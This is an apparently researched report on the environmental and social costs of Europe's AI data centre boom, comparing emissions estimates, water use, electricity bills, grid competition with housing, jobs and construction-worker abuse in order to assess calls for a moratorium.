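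British estimates differ by far more than a factor of 13. Government analysts concluded that emissions from data centres would be negligible even if the sector expanded rapidly. In *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Gabbatiss (2026) argued that emissions could be hundreds of times higher than the government estimate. Two estimates for the same amount of computing can differ this much only if one is based on almost carbon-free electricity.

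The estimate also depends on whether it uses average or marginal emissions. The 200 g in the table is an average over all the power stations on a grid. When a new data centre switches on, wind farms and nuclear plants are usually already producing all they can, so a gas plant has to burn more, and the effect in that hour is closer to 400 g. Over several years, revenue from the extra demand can also help fund new wind and solar farms, which lowers the figure. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, considers this longer period in *Energy supply for AI* and expects renewables and nuclear to provide 85% of the electricity for European data centres by 2030. If gas supplied the other 15%, the average would be 60 g, and the example site would emit about 48,000 tonnes a year.

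### The Investigate Europe analysis

The largest estimate for Europe appeared on 3 December 2026, four weeks after the protests. Investigate Europe, a cross-border team of journalists, had spent a year with media partners compiling a database of about 2,900 active and planned data centres in 32 countries. *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that existing sites emit an estimated 17 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, and that the roughly 800 planned ones could raise this to around 130 million. *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), the version on Investigate Europe's website, puts the increase at 116 million tonnes, about as much as Belgium emits. According to *AI Datacentres in Europe Could Add 116m Tonnes of Yearly Emissions* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the Guardian's report on the same data, electricity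 use would rise from 77 TWh to as much as 733 TWh.

Operators often refused or ignored the journalists' requests for information, so the team based its estimates on commercial sources, operators' public declarations, national databases and planning documents. Two French partners, the non-profit Data for Good and the consultancy Hubblo, also analysed satellite images. The data are more complete for some countries than for others. Estimates for planned sites are based on the power the developer has announced, since they have no consumption to measure yet, and the totals are calculated as if these sites run at full capacity.

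The Commission declined to comment because it did not know the timeframe, assumptions and methods behind the figures. That complaint is reasonable, since the figures depend heavily on their assumptions, but Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam points out that the authorities hold the real data and keep them from the public.

Dividing the emissions by the electricity use gives about 220 g of CO2 per kWh for existing sites and 177 g for planned ones. Both figures are near the European average, so the analysis does not depend on most new sites burning gas. Total emissions are high because of the amount of electricity used. An extra 656 TWh a year is an average draw of 75 GW, or about 58 GW of IT load at a PUE of 1.3.

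The EU has around 9 GW of data centre capacity today. Tripling that, as the Commission wants, would add 18 GW, equal to 180 sites like the one in the example. They would use about 143 TWh a year and, at 177 g per kWh, emit 25 million tonnes. The 116 million tonnes therefore cover every project developers have announced, both in the EU and in countries outside it, including Britain. The EU's target accounts for perhaps a fifth of that total.

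The emissions are also concentrated, with 76 hyperscale projects causing almost a third of the current total. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta operate half of these projects. Google's sites at Eemshaven and Middenmeer in the Netherlands and Saint-Ghislain in Belgium rank highest, and each uses an estimated 1 TWh or more a year. The team estimates that Eemshaven alone emits as much as nearly 100,000 average EU residents. A moratorium with a high size threshold could therefore still cover much of the growth.

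Future demand would also vary between countries. In nine countries, the planned sites could use more than a third of the electricity that domestic renewables now generate. They could use more than Britain's entire current renewable output and more than twice Finland's. These comparisons are more useful than the one with Belgium because they show how much clean power a country would have to add before data centres stopped competing for it with heat pumps and electric cars.

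### How many of the planned sites will developers build?

Schmidt and Joyner themselves doubt that developers will complete every project. Developers often apply for several sites or grid connections and use only one, and applying costs little compared with building a data centre.

The queue for grid connections in Britain shows that announced projects are a poor guide to what gets built. According to *Pipe dream*, a newsletter on British infrastructure (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), the energy regulator Ofgem reported in July 2026 that the queue had grown from 41 to 125 GW in seven months, and that about 73 GW of it was for data centres. Nobody expects data centres alone to add 73 GW to a peak demand of 45 GW.

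Planned capacity shrinks when developers have to commit money. After the American utility Ohio Power began requiring financial commitments from large customers, its list of projects fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). If the European pipeline shrank in the same proportion, and the remaining sites ran at 70% of capacity on average, they would use about 200 TWh of extra electricity a year and add about 35 million tonnes of emissions. This is a rough guess, because the European pipeline may not shrink as Ohio's did. Bot Mutiny also mentions a February analysis that found up to half of the projects due to open in 2026 could face delays, but delayed data centres would still cause emissions once they opened.

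The IEA's projections suggest an even smaller increase, at least before 2030. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the world's data centres will use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Investigate Europe's 733 TWh would be more than three quarters of that 2030 total, although Europe had only about 15% of global capacity in 2024. The IEA's earlier *Energy demand from AI* projects that consumption will grow by about 240 TWh in the United States and 175 TWh in China by 2030. Together, that is nearly 80% of global growth, which leaves little more than 100 TWh for the rest of the world, including Europe.

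Data centres are also only one of several reasons Europe needs more power. The IEA expects them to cause 10% of the growth in EU electricity demand to 2030 under current policies, with the rest coming from sources such as heating, transport and a recovery in manufacturing. Their effect varies by country, however. According to SolarQuarter's *IEA Warns Europe Must Upgrade Energy Systems* (2025), new sites could account for a tenth of peak demand in Spain and the Netherlands, about twice the share expected in Germany or France.

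The objection that many projects are speculative therefore seriously weakens the figure of 116 million tonnes. It weakens the premise less, because even 35 million tonnes would be twice what European data centres emit now. The IEA also thinks growth could be stronger after 2030, once manufacturers have caught up with orders for chips and electrical equipment, and a data centre approved today will probably still be running then.

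### The estimate from Beyond Fossil Fuels

Beyond Fossil Fuels, a coalition that wants Europe's power sector to be free of fossil fuels by 2035, published its own figures in the same week, based on the Commission's target rather than developers' announcements. Its *Big tech/big threat* (2026) puts the possible extra demand at 238.8 TWh, about as much electricity as Spain uses in a year. Euronews' *Europe's data centre boom* (2026) put the comparison with Spain in its headline. The figure is well above the 143 TWh calculated earlier for a tripling, so the group must have assumed a larger starting capacity, heavier use of the servers or less efficient buildings.

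If gas powers half of the new capacity, the group expects 205 million tonnes of additional CO2. This is very unlikely to be an annual figure. At 400 g of CO2 per kWh, generating half of 238.8 TWh from gas would emit about 48 million tonnes a year, so reaching 205 million would take more than four years.

Beyond Fossil Fuels has published multi-year totals before. In *SYSTEM OVERLOAD* (2025), it warned of 121 million tonnes over six years. Euronews (2025) reported the study's annual figures in February 2025: 5 million tonnes from new EU data centres in 2025, rising to roughly 39 million in 2030 if fossil fuels met the demand. Over six years, that path adds up to roughly 121 million tonnes. Per year, the group's new estimate is less than half of Investigate Europe's, even though its total of 205 million tonnes is higher than Investigate Europe's 116 million.

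| Estimate | Extra electricity per year | Extra emissions | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Joyner | 656 TWh | 116 million tonnes a year | all planned sites in 32 countries, at full capacity |
| The same, discounted | about 200 TWh | about 35 million tonnes a year | 43% of the pipeline, 70% average use |
| Beyond Fossil Fuels | 238.8 TWh | 205 million tonnes, probably over several years | EU capacity triples, half of the new capacity on gas |
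| Tripling from 9 GW | about 143 TWh | about 25 million tonnes a year | 70% average use, 177 g per kWh |
| IEA | little more than 100 TWh by 2030 | – | the whole world outside the US and China |

The emissions estimate depends on the assumed share of gas, which is open to question. Under the IEA's forecast of 85% renewables and nuclear, the same 238.8 TWh would cause about 14 million tonnes of emissions a year instead of 48 million. Beyond Fossil Fuels wants the EU to pause hyperscale projects and the Commission's proposed law to speed up construction until a comprehensive impact assessment is complete. That assessment would first have to settle what share of the electricity would come from gas.

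### Sites with their own gas plants

A developer that faces a long wait for a grid connection can build a gas-fired power plant next to the data centre. BloombergNEF found that these plants emit more per kWh than the grid in the markets where developers are building them. Many developers describe the plants as temporary, but once a plant is running, keeping it going may be cheaper than switching to the grid.

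On-site gas power for data centres is so far mostly an American development. Of the 181 GW of gas-fired capacity that developers have proposed alongside data centres, 165 GW is in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026), which stresses that proposals are not a forecast. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030, also mostly in the US. Turbines are scarce, and a site that relies on its own plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses.

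A few such sites could still add substantially to data centre emissions in Europe. Under the worked example's assumptions, a 1 GW data centre running entirely on gas would emit 3.2 million tonnes a year, almost a fifth of what all European data centres emit now. In Britain, Anthony at GridteamAI calculates that the gas secured for seven data centre connections could produce at least a third of the gas power in one official pathway for 2030. The campaign group Foxglove argues in *Just two new data centres will pump out more planet-heating carbon emissions* that two planned sites, Wapseys Wood and Quest Park, are incompatible with a serious plan for net zero by 2050.

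BloombergNEF concludes that connecting data centres to the grid faster is the more sustainable option in developed markets. A moratorium that covers only grid connections could increase emissions by pushing data centres towards on-site gas, which Irish data centres have already been turning to. A moratorium on building permits or a ban on gas-fired sites would avoid this problem. Ireland's new rules instead require developers to match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy, although BloombergNEF expects them to stimulate investment in gas as well.

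### The carbon cap

An economist might object that new data centres cannot raise the EU's emissions. Power plants in the EU have to surrender an allowance for every tonne of CO2 they emit, and the EU issues fewer allowances each year. If a data centre causes a gas plant to burn more, the plant's owner has to buy allowances that a steelworks or another power company would otherwise have used, so total emissions stay the same. Large on-site gas plants need allowances too, and Britain runs a similar market.

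When Schmidt and Joyner asked Sini Matikainen of the London School of Economics about their findings, she said that the more of the budget data centres use, "the less there's available for other sectors". Other companies would have to cut emissions faster or pay more for allowances, and part of that cost would reach household bills. She also fears that treating AI as a strategic priority will increase the pressure on politicians to delay or weaken the targets.

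Both arguments can be right. As long as the cap holds, other industries have to make up for the 116 million tonnes with cuts of their own, and total emissions do not rise. If governments loosen the cap because electricity and allowances have become too expensive, the data centres will add to total emissions. How likely that is depends more on politics than on engineering, but the risk grows as more data centres are built.

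The cap also doesn't cover emissions abroad. Beyond Fossil Fuels expects imports of liquefied natural gas to rise by 27 million tonnes, with 16.7 million of those coming from the United States. European allowances cover the CO2 from burning that gas in European power plants but not the methane that leaks from American wells and pipelines. Emissions from the factories in Asia that make the chips are outside the cap as well.

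### Renewable power contracts

Google replied, correctly, that Investigate Europe's analysis left out the company's clean energy purchases. Google says it has supported more than 1 GW of new clean energy in the Netherlands, where its operations ran on 82% carbon-free energy in 2025, measured hour by hour. The figure for Saint-Ghislain was 79%. The company has signed agreements for more than 4.5 GW of wind and solar power across Europe.

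Such contracts vary in how much they achieve. The weakest is a certificate for renewable power that an existing wind farm produced at some point in the year. It changes little, because the wind farm would have run anyway and the data centre still uses gas power when the wind drops. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the environmental group ECOS found that data centre emissions could be up to 662% higher than companies disclose, partly because certificates mask the use of fossil fuels.

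A long-term contract that enables a developer to finance a new wind farm is worth much more. Hourly matching is stricter still, because solar power generated at noon cannot count towards consumption at midnight. If gas supplied the 18% of electricity that Google's Dutch operations did not match with clean power hour by hour, their emissions would average 72 g per kWh. At that rate, the example site would emit 57,000 tonnes a year instead of 159,000. But Google's hourly score includes clean power that was already on the grid, so the company cannot take credit for all of the difference.

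Contracts of this kind weaken the case against an operator that has them, but do much less to weaken the case against the whole pipeline of planned data centres. If new wind and solar farms produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, matching 656 TWh a year would take about 300 GW of them. Even the 143 TWh from a tripling would need 65 GW, on top of what Europe has to build for cars, heating and industry.

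### Efficiency and savings from AI

Defenders of AI point out that it is becoming more efficient, and the IEA agrees. The energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people are also giving AI more demanding tasks. Generating a video or running an agent, a program that works through a long task on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Energy consumption at AI-focused data centres still rose by 50% in 2025.

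The agency also estimates that known uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules (around 3,600 TWh) of energy a year by 2035, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. That is about 3% of the world's final energy consumption and several times what data centres use. Irion calls the EU's reliance on such benefits a bet on the "rather uncertain contribution of computing and AI". Optimising a factory or a power grid may also need very little computing, so Europe could perhaps get most of the savings without most of the new data centres.

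### Would the emissions move abroad?

If a European freeze drives projects to countries with dirtier electricity, world emissions could rise. In *Climate Divide Data Centers*, the German research institute Öko-Institut compares regions by emissions per kWh used by the computers, including the emissions from cooling. The European average is 263 g, against 414 g in the United States, 695 g in China and 900 g in India. At these rates, the 100 MW site would emit about 161,000 tonnes a year in Europe, 254,000 in the US and 552,000 in India.

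By these figures, a freeze that stopped 100 average European sites would reduce world emissions only if fewer than 64 of them were built in the United States instead. The limit is 38 for China and 29 for India. A new American site with its own gas plant emits more than the national average, which would lower the American limit to about 50.

There is no good estimate of how many projects would move. Singapore's pause sent much construction to Johor, but Johor is next door and had cheap land and power. Some European projects have to stay near their customers or under European jurisdiction, but others, particularly those that train AI models, could go almost anywhere. The shortage of components makes relocation more likely for the next year or so. The IEA expects a type of memory essential to AI chips to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027, and while chips are scarce, any that a company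 cannot install in Europe will probably go to a data centre elsewhere.

The carbon cap makes the objection stronger. The break-even calculation assumes that stopping a European site removes its emissions. Under a strict cap, other companies would use the site's allowances and emit the same amount. Even one site that moved to a country without a cap would then add to the world total. A defender of the moratorium has to argue that the cap will be loosened, or that most of the projects would not be built anywhere.

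A continent-wide freeze would also treat very different sites alike. On a grid at 30 g per kWh, the example site emits about 24,000 tonnes a year. Moving it to an average American location would multiply its emissions by more than ten. Stopping a gas-fired site in England carries much less risk of raising emissions, since few places have dirtier power. On climate grounds, a pause that began with gas-fired sites would be easier to defend than one that covered every site above a certain size.

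### Water

Water that evaporates in Aragón is lost to the local river basin, and savings in Sweden do not replace it. Schmidt and Joyner count hundreds of planned sites in water-stressed regions and single out an Amazon data centre near Huesca in Aragón, where droughts are common.

Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. In hot weather, the cheapest way to remove it is often to evaporate water. Evaporating one litre removes about two thirds of a kWh of heat. The servers in the 100 MW example use 613 gigawatt-hours a year, so removing all their heat this way would take about 900 million litres. Most sites need less water because outside air can cool them for part of the year.

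Reliable water figures for individual sites are scarce. The web page *Investigation I · Data Centres* puts Amazon's water use in Aragón at 500 million litres a year and credits the figure to the EthicalGEO initiative. This is weak evidence, though the amount is physically plausible. It would cover the household use of about 10,000 people or irrigate about 70 hectares of maize. That is little compared with the irrigation of a farming region, but it could be a lot for a village that shares the same supply. An annual total also doesn't show when the water is used. Evaporative cooling uses the most in the hottest weeks, when farms and households need it too.

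Power stations also use water. A study reported by Euronews (2025) found that this indirect use can be up to four times the direct use for cooling, and that technology companies rarely disclose it. It estimated AI's worldwide water footprint in 2025 at 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres. The ratio of indirect to direct use depends heavily on the power supply. A nuclear or coal plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 2.5 litres per kWh and an efficient gas plant less than one, while wind turbines and solar panels need almost none.

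A United Nations University report found that data centres' water footprint could match the annual domestic needs of 1.3 billion people by the end of the decade (Chua, 2026, *AI data centres’ electricity use nears country-scale levels, finds report*). The report also put the sector's 2025 emissions at 189 million tonnes, according to WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers*. Unlike emissions, water use in wet and dry places cannot sensibly be added together, because a global total gives little indication of whether a particular river can supply the water.

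An operator can cool its servers with almost no water by using electric chillers, which work like refrigerators, but this takes more electricity. If chillers raised the example site's PUE by 0.1, it would use another 61 gigawatt-hours a year and emit about 12,000 more tonnes of CO2 on an average grid. Even if all that extra power came from plants with cooling towers, they would evaporate at most about 150 million litres, far less than the 900 million saved. This is usually worthwhile in a dry region, and in Spain the chillers would use the most electricity on sunny afternoons, when solar power is plentiful.

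Water use is the easiest of the three impacts to reduce without a moratorium, because a permit can require dry cooling. Relocation can also be a reason to refuse a project. If Aragón refuses one and it moves to a rainy region with clean power, both the river and the climate benefit.

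## The claim that residents and bill-payers carry the cost

The coalition also argues that ordinary people bear the burdens of data centres while the profits go elsewhere. This argument combines four complaints: higher electricity bills, homes that can't get a grid connection, few local jobs, and nuisance such as noise and lost green space. The evidence is much stronger for some of these complaints than for others.

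### How a large new customer changes other people's bills

An electricity bill covers the energy, the network that carries it, and taxes. Most network costs are fixed and shared by all customers, so a data centre can raise or lower what others pay for the network. Suppose a region's network costs €1 billion a year and carries 10 TWh a year, and then a group of data centres arrives that is expected to use 2 TWh a year.

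| Case | Network cost per year | Electricity carried | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centres | €1 billion | 10 TWh | €100 |
| They use spare capacity | €1 billion | 12 TWh | €83 |
| They need new network | €1.4 billion | 12 TWh | €117 |
| They need it but use only half the power they expected | €1.4 billion | 11 TWh | €127 |
| The new network also serves 3 TWh of other new demand | €1.4 billion | 15 TWh | €93 |

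In this example, other customers break even if the new network costs €200 million a year, which is what the data centres would pay for their 2 TWh at the old rate. If the network costs less, other customers gain.

The last two rows matter most in the European debate. Developers often reserve more grid capacity than they use, and if the network charges by the megawatt-hour used, everyone else covers the shortfall. A regulator can prevent this by charging for the megawatts reserved. Operators say that other customers also use the upgrades built for data centres. This is true where heat pumps, factories and car chargers also need the same cables and substations, but not where a new line serves a single remote campus.

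Data centres can also raise the price of the energy itself, though they don't always. In a wholesale market, the most expensive power station running usually sets the price for all of them. For example, customers might need 4,000 MW in a given hour, including 300 MW for data centres. If a gas plant at €120 per MWh has to supply the last 300 MW, and the most expensive plant needed without the data centres would have cost €60, the data centres have doubled the price for everyone. The other customers pay an extra €222,000 for that hour. On a windy night, though, the same data centres may only use power from wind farms that would otherwise have had to switch off.

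### Irish bills

Ireland is the extreme case. Data centres used 7,663 GWh there in 2025, or 23% of metered electricity, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO). Campaigners are right that this is more than all urban homes used (18%), but press reports that data centres use as much as all the country's homes are wrong, because households used 28%. Data centres have accounted for about three quarters of the growth in Irish electricity consumption since 2015, while consumption by all other customers combined has risen by only 8%.

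The main evidence on bills is Fearon's *The Cost of Data Centres* (2026), which estimates that data centres cost the average household €360 between 2015 and 2023. Fearon used grid data and wholesale prices to model how the price rises with demand, then estimated how much of the price was due to data centres. According to CUSP's *The Cost of Data Centres* (2026), a summary from the research centre where he is a fellow, data centres' constant demand made gas plants set the price more often.

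That is €40 a year on average, but the cost varied widely from year to year. The Journal's *Ireland's data centre energy drain* reports that data centres added 8.5% to household bills in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up the price of gas. The same article gives the nine-year cost as €263 per household instead of €360, although both figures come from a total of €715 million. The €263 figure implies 2.7 million households, but Ireland has fewer than 2 million, so €360 is the better figure. The lower figure may come from dividing the total by the number of electricity meters, which is about 2.6 million.

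Friends of the Earth Ireland and Beyond Fossil Fuels, which both want limits on the industry, commissioned the study. The size of the estimated effect is plausible. If households used about 9 TWh a year, €715 million works out at a little under one cent per kWh. The comparison with an Ireland without data centres is harder to defend, because investors would probably have built fewer power stations and wind farms there. The study covers only wholesale prices, so it leaves out any change in network charges.

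Northern Ireland shares a wholesale electricity market with the Republic. Its Utility Regulator told FactCheckNI, for *Energy on this island* (2026), that new demand can put "upward or downward pressure" on prices, and that the effect of data centres is hard to separate from those of gas prices, carbon prices and the weather. Data centres have very probably raised Irish bills, given how much of the island's power comes from gas, but the exact amount is uncertain.

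Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Data centres have drained €715 million from the Irish economy* (2026) goes further than the study supports. Higher wholesale prices move money from customers to the owners of power stations, some of whom are Irish, so not all of the €715 million left the economy. The group also warns that households could pay between €295 and €644 more by 2034. The group's *The cost of data centre growth in Ireland* (2026) explains that the scenarios behind these figures cover data centres that already have contracts. A moratorium on new sites would do little to prevent that cost.

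### Bills in the rest of Europe

Few other countries are close to Ireland's position. Data centres used 4.6% of Dutch electricity in 2024, according to DutchNews.nl (2026), and FactCheckNI cites an estimate of about 2.5% for Great Britain. At these shares, any effect on the national wholesale price is likely to be small and hard to separate from the effect of gas prices. The greater risk for these countries is in the network charge, because they would have to build grid capacity before they knew how much power the data centres would use.

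Beyond Fossil Fuels estimates that tripling data centre capacity would add €73.45 billion in grid costs and fossil fuel payments across the EU. This figure is better read as the gross cost of the expansion than as a forecast of what residents will pay. Households would not pay all of it, because they use less than a third of the EU's electricity, and data centres buy their own power and pay network charges. If the EU's roughly 200 million households did pay the full amount, it would come to about €370 each over whatever period the estimate covers.

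Rosi Leonard of Friends of the Earth Ireland linked the issue to energy poverty when she spoke to Jahangir. Even a small rise in the price per kWh hurts most in homes that already struggle to pay. Fearon estimates that the poorest Irish households paid €209 extra between 2021 and 2023.

### Homes waiting for power in London

The evidence that data centres compete with housing is stronger, because a substation has a fixed capacity and one customer can take what another needs. Electricity networks have traditionally connected customers in the order they applied, so a data centre that reserved 50 MW years ago can hold up a housing estate that applied later, even if its server halls are still half empty.

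In 2022 parts of the grid in the west London boroughs of Hillingdon, Hounslow and Ealing reached full capacity, and new housing there stopped temporarily. By November, 19 developments with around 5,300 homes were waiting for a connection, according to UK Property Forums. City officials, the regulator Ofgem and National Grid then found short-term fixes that allowed more than 12,000 homes to connect by early 2025.

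The London Assembly's planning committee published the findings of its investigation, *Data Centres delay housing delivery*, in December 2025. The text is more careful than the headline, describing growing electricity demand, "including the expansion of data centres", as a key factor in housing delays. The committee expects demand from London's data centres to grow by between 200% and 600%. It did not call for a moratorium. It asked the government to create a separate planning category for data centres, and it wants a data centre policy in the next London Plan, so that planners can deal with their power needs before approving them.

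Data centres delayed homes in west London, but engineers and regulators got most of those homes connected within about two years, without a pause on data centres. It is less certain that such fixes will be enough in future. London Assembly's *Can London's energy grid support new housing and economic growth* says the city needs 880,000 new homes over the next decade, while the grid upgrades may not be complete until 2037.

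### Does one Microsoft site delay 30,000 homes?

Turki reported that Geef Tegengas, which organised the occupation in Amsterdam, says Microsoft's data centre will delay the construction of 30,000 homes. The number is real, but it refers to the effect of the grid shortage across the whole city. Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam* traces it to a letter from the municipal executive to the city council. According to the letter, 591 customers of the grid company Liander are waiting for a new or larger connection, and capacity will remain short for at least ten years. The shortage threatens to delay 30,000 homes, and the city also can't build 50 schools and daycare centres or renovate another 50.

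Thorne and colleagues make a similar mistake. They write that housing and 50 schools and daycares could not go ahead because a large data centre "got priority access" to the grid. In April 2026 the Dutch housing minister told parliament that nobody had explicitly decided to put the data centre ahead of homes (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2026). The developer had contracted its capacity before the grid operator declared a shortage and set up a waiting list.

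The minister also conceded part of the protesters' claim, answering yes when asked whether the project would leave less space and power for homes, care and schools. The three towers each have a 33 MW connection, for a total of 99 MW. If a new home adds about 2 kW to peak demand, the 30,000 delayed homes would need about 60 MW. One data centre therefore has more capacity than all of those homes would need, although power from a substation in the port can't necessarily reach a building site across the city.

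It would be fair to claim that the Microsoft site is one of the largest single contributors to a shortage that threatens 30,000 homes, though there would still be a shortage without it. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that 62,000 homes in Eindhoven might go unbuilt because the local operator had not reserved capacity for housing, and that another 60,000 were at risk in Almere and Amsterdam.

Amsterdam already has a moratorium, but homes there are still waiting for power. A freeze on new applications keeps the shortage from getting worse, but it doesn't cancel existing contracts. Since April 2024, the Dutch regulator's rules have also given some uses, including housing, priority when capacity is scarce. Commercial data centres get no priority unless a vital service such as a hospital needs them. Amsterdam's city government told the regulator that several schools, housing projects and refugee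 shelters had already received power under these rules, although the city expects the shortage to last until at least 2031 and possibly 2036. For housing, priority in the queue achieves much of what a moratorium would, and it also puts homes ahead of other commercial customers.

### Permanent jobs, subsidies and taxes

Data centres employ few people for their size. Thorne and colleagues give 3,300 direct jobs for Ireland, or 0.1% of the workforce. Irish data centres drew 875 MW on average in 2025, which works out at just under four permanent jobs per MW. At that rate, the 100 MW example site would employ about 340 people. The Microsoft campus in Amsterdam would employ about 270, or one for every €3.7 million of its €1 billion cost. Tripling EU capacity would create around 60,000 permanent jobs in a Union with more than 200 million workers. That estimate may be too high, because AI hardware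 uses more power per hall and the number of technicians probably won't rise in proportion.

Rural sites show the same pattern. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Infrastructure or Intrusion*, Google's and Microsoft's data centres in North Holland had 530 full-time workers in early 2022, including 135 security staff at Microsoft. The greenhouses at Agriport A7, a business park in the same area, employed 2,450.

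The industry uses a much broader count of jobs. Computer Weekly cites 150,000 to 250,000 jobs and about €26 billion for Dutch digital infrastructure as a whole. Many of those people work for companies that need a data centre somewhere, but not necessarily in their own town or even their own country. These figures are relevant to whether the Netherlands should have any data centres, but they are little help in judging what residents gain from the next one.

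Construction temporarily employs more people, and a large site can have up to 2,000 workers. If the 100 MW example site reached that number, it would have 20 construction workers per MW, nearly six times its permanent staff. But specialised crews move from one project to the next, and many workers come from abroad, so local unemployment may barely change.

Weak employment matters more when the public has paid to attract the project. AlgorithmWatch says that large technology companies privately promise regional officials that they will create jobs, and get public land and tax breaks in return. That secrecy makes it hard to calculate the subsidy per job across Europe. But even a subsidy that is small relative to the electricity bill can be large per employee. A tax discount of one cent per kWh would be worth €8 million a year to the example site, or more than €23,000 for each permanent job.

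Defenders of data centres point to the taxes that technology companies pay. AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland’s Data Center Crisis Means for the EU’s AI Sovereignty Plans*, which is critical of the boom, acknowledges that the sector has become a major source of Irish government revenue. But most of that money depends on where the companies have their headquarters and book their profits, so a government that refused another data centre would not automatically lose it. Property taxes depend on the building itself, so they are a better argument for a town, provided the local authority keeps the revenue and hasn't given a discount.

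Voluntary contributions are very small compared with the cost of a campus. Microsoft (2025) says it has contributed nearly $7 million to communities around Middenmeer in North Holland since 2018, or about $1 million a year. That pays for useful programmes, including coding lessons and technical education.

### Waste heat

Free or cheap heat would benefit the neighbours more directly. At 70% average use, the 78 MW of computers in Amsterdam would give off about 480 GWh of heat a year, enough in theory for 48,000 homes that each need 10 MWh. In practice, the heat is lukewarm and mostly needs heat pumps, it arrives in summer as well as winter, and delivering it requires new pipes.

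The province made sure that Microsoft's site can supply heat to a building across the street, but that building does not exist yet. In the east of the city, MeerEnergie, a residents' cooperative with 1,000 members, has a smaller, more concrete plan to heat 5,000 homes from a data centre at Amsterdam Science Park. The municipality of Amsterdam set aside €2.1 million for a loan to develop it.

Residents and the city are taking on much of the work and risk there. Waste heat is a good reason to prefer a site next to a dense neighbourhood with a heat network. It is a much weaker reply to people in rural areas, who live too far apart for the pipes to be worth their cost. Planners can require a connection to a heat network as a condition of the permit, but they need a buyer for the heat before the data centre opens.

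### The workers on the building sites

Some of the worst harm falls on the workers who build data centres, rather than on residents or bill-payers. Investigate Europe and media partners in nine countries spent five months investigating data centre building sites in Sweden, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands. *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe’s Data Center Workers* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026) describes serious injuries, unpaid wages, squalid housing and intimidation, mostly among migrant workers. The evidence comes from interviews and dozens of health records, payslips, messages, photographs and videos.

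One of the workers, a Romanian electrical tester whom they call Sandu Dumitrescu, was finishing an almost ten-hour shift at Google's campus in Saint-Ghislain, Belgium, when he was asked to do two more tests. He says he felt unable to refuse because he was on a week-by-week contract and others had lost their jobs after saying no. His protective suit was locked away, and he did not fetch it. Managers had confirmed that the lines were dead, he says, but on the second test they were live. The blast burned 12% of his body, and doctors kept him in a coma for five days.

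Belgium's labour inspectorate closed its investigation in October and found no wrongdoing. Dumitrescu says the inspectors never interviewed him. Google told the journalists that it requires all suppliers to obey local labour law and provide safe conditions, and that it maintains a dialogue with unions. But unions in seven countries reported difficulty getting onto certain sites, and a Danish representative called some of them "more closed than a state prison".

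Official cases in Sweden support the claim that the problem goes beyond one accident. *Kritik mot säkerheten på svenska datacenterbyggen* (Gasslander, 2026) reports that the work safety authority has examined more than 50 cases of suspected poor or dangerous conditions at data centre sites in five years. In Gävle, employees worked up to 50 or 60 hours a week without overtime or holiday pay and lived in cramped, unheated housing, even in winter. Romanian workers at a Microsoft development in Sweden have since won €1.3 million in a deal with an Irish construction firm, according to the Investigate Europe page that carries *Electrocutions, ‘mental terror’ and withheld wages* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026).

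None of this shows that data centres are more dangerous to build than hospitals or motorways. Construction as a whole had 776 deaths in the EU in 2024, nearly a quarter of all fatal workplace accidents. Data centre projects may be distinctive in combining tight deadlines, long chains of subcontractors and client secrecy, which together make it hard for a worker to find out who is responsible. A moratorium would end both the abuse and the jobs on the projects it stopped. Inspections, access for unions and liability for the main contractor would address the abuse more directly, and on other building sites too.

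### Noise, views and land

Chillers and fans make noise day and night, and operators also have to test their backup generators, which usually burn diesel. The nuisance depends heavily on distance. Noise from a single source in the open falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a machine that produces 50 decibels at 100 metres produces about 38 at 400. A data centre behind a row of gardens can therefore keep people awake even if an identical one in a port might bother nobody.

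Existing rules can limit the noise, but authorities sometimes relax them. In July 2025 the province of North Holland allowed Microsoft's Amsterdam site to deviate from the plan that divides the permitted noise among companies on the industrial estate. An appeal was still under way in April 2026. The city had earlier approved 85-metre towers, which are taller than its zoning plan allowed.

Tall buildings save land. The Amsterdam towers have less than 10 hectares of floor space for 99 MW, while Meta's abandoned project at Zeewolde would have taken 166 hectares of farmland for 200 MW. In Amsterdam's built-up Zuidoost district, where the city wants to build 8,000 homes, Dylan Bakker of the group Stop Datacenter Zuidoost objects to a planned Equinix data centre because he sees "zero benefits for the neighbourhood".

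Generating a data centre's electricity can take far more land than the data centre itself. In a sunny region, a hectare of solar panels produces very roughly 1 GWh a year, so generating as much electricity as the 100 MW example site uses would take about 800 hectares. Thorne and colleagues claim that data centre projects in one large Spanish region would take up to 32% of the land set aside for renewable energy. This is credible if the figure includes the solar and wind farms that supply the sites, but hardly credible if it covers only the buildings.

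Nuisance varies more from place to place than the other three complaints, and it is a good reason to refuse particular sites, but it gives the least support to a pause across the continent. A zoning plan that keeps data centres on industrial land also protects green space for longer than a moratorium does.

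## The EU's plan to triple capacity, and whether a freeze could stand beside it

Zoning plans, noise limits and building permits are mostly national and local matters in the EU. The Commission now wants common rules for some of these matters so that developers can build data centres faster. A government considering a moratorium would therefore have to check whether EU law still allowed one.

### From the Action Plan to a legal proposal

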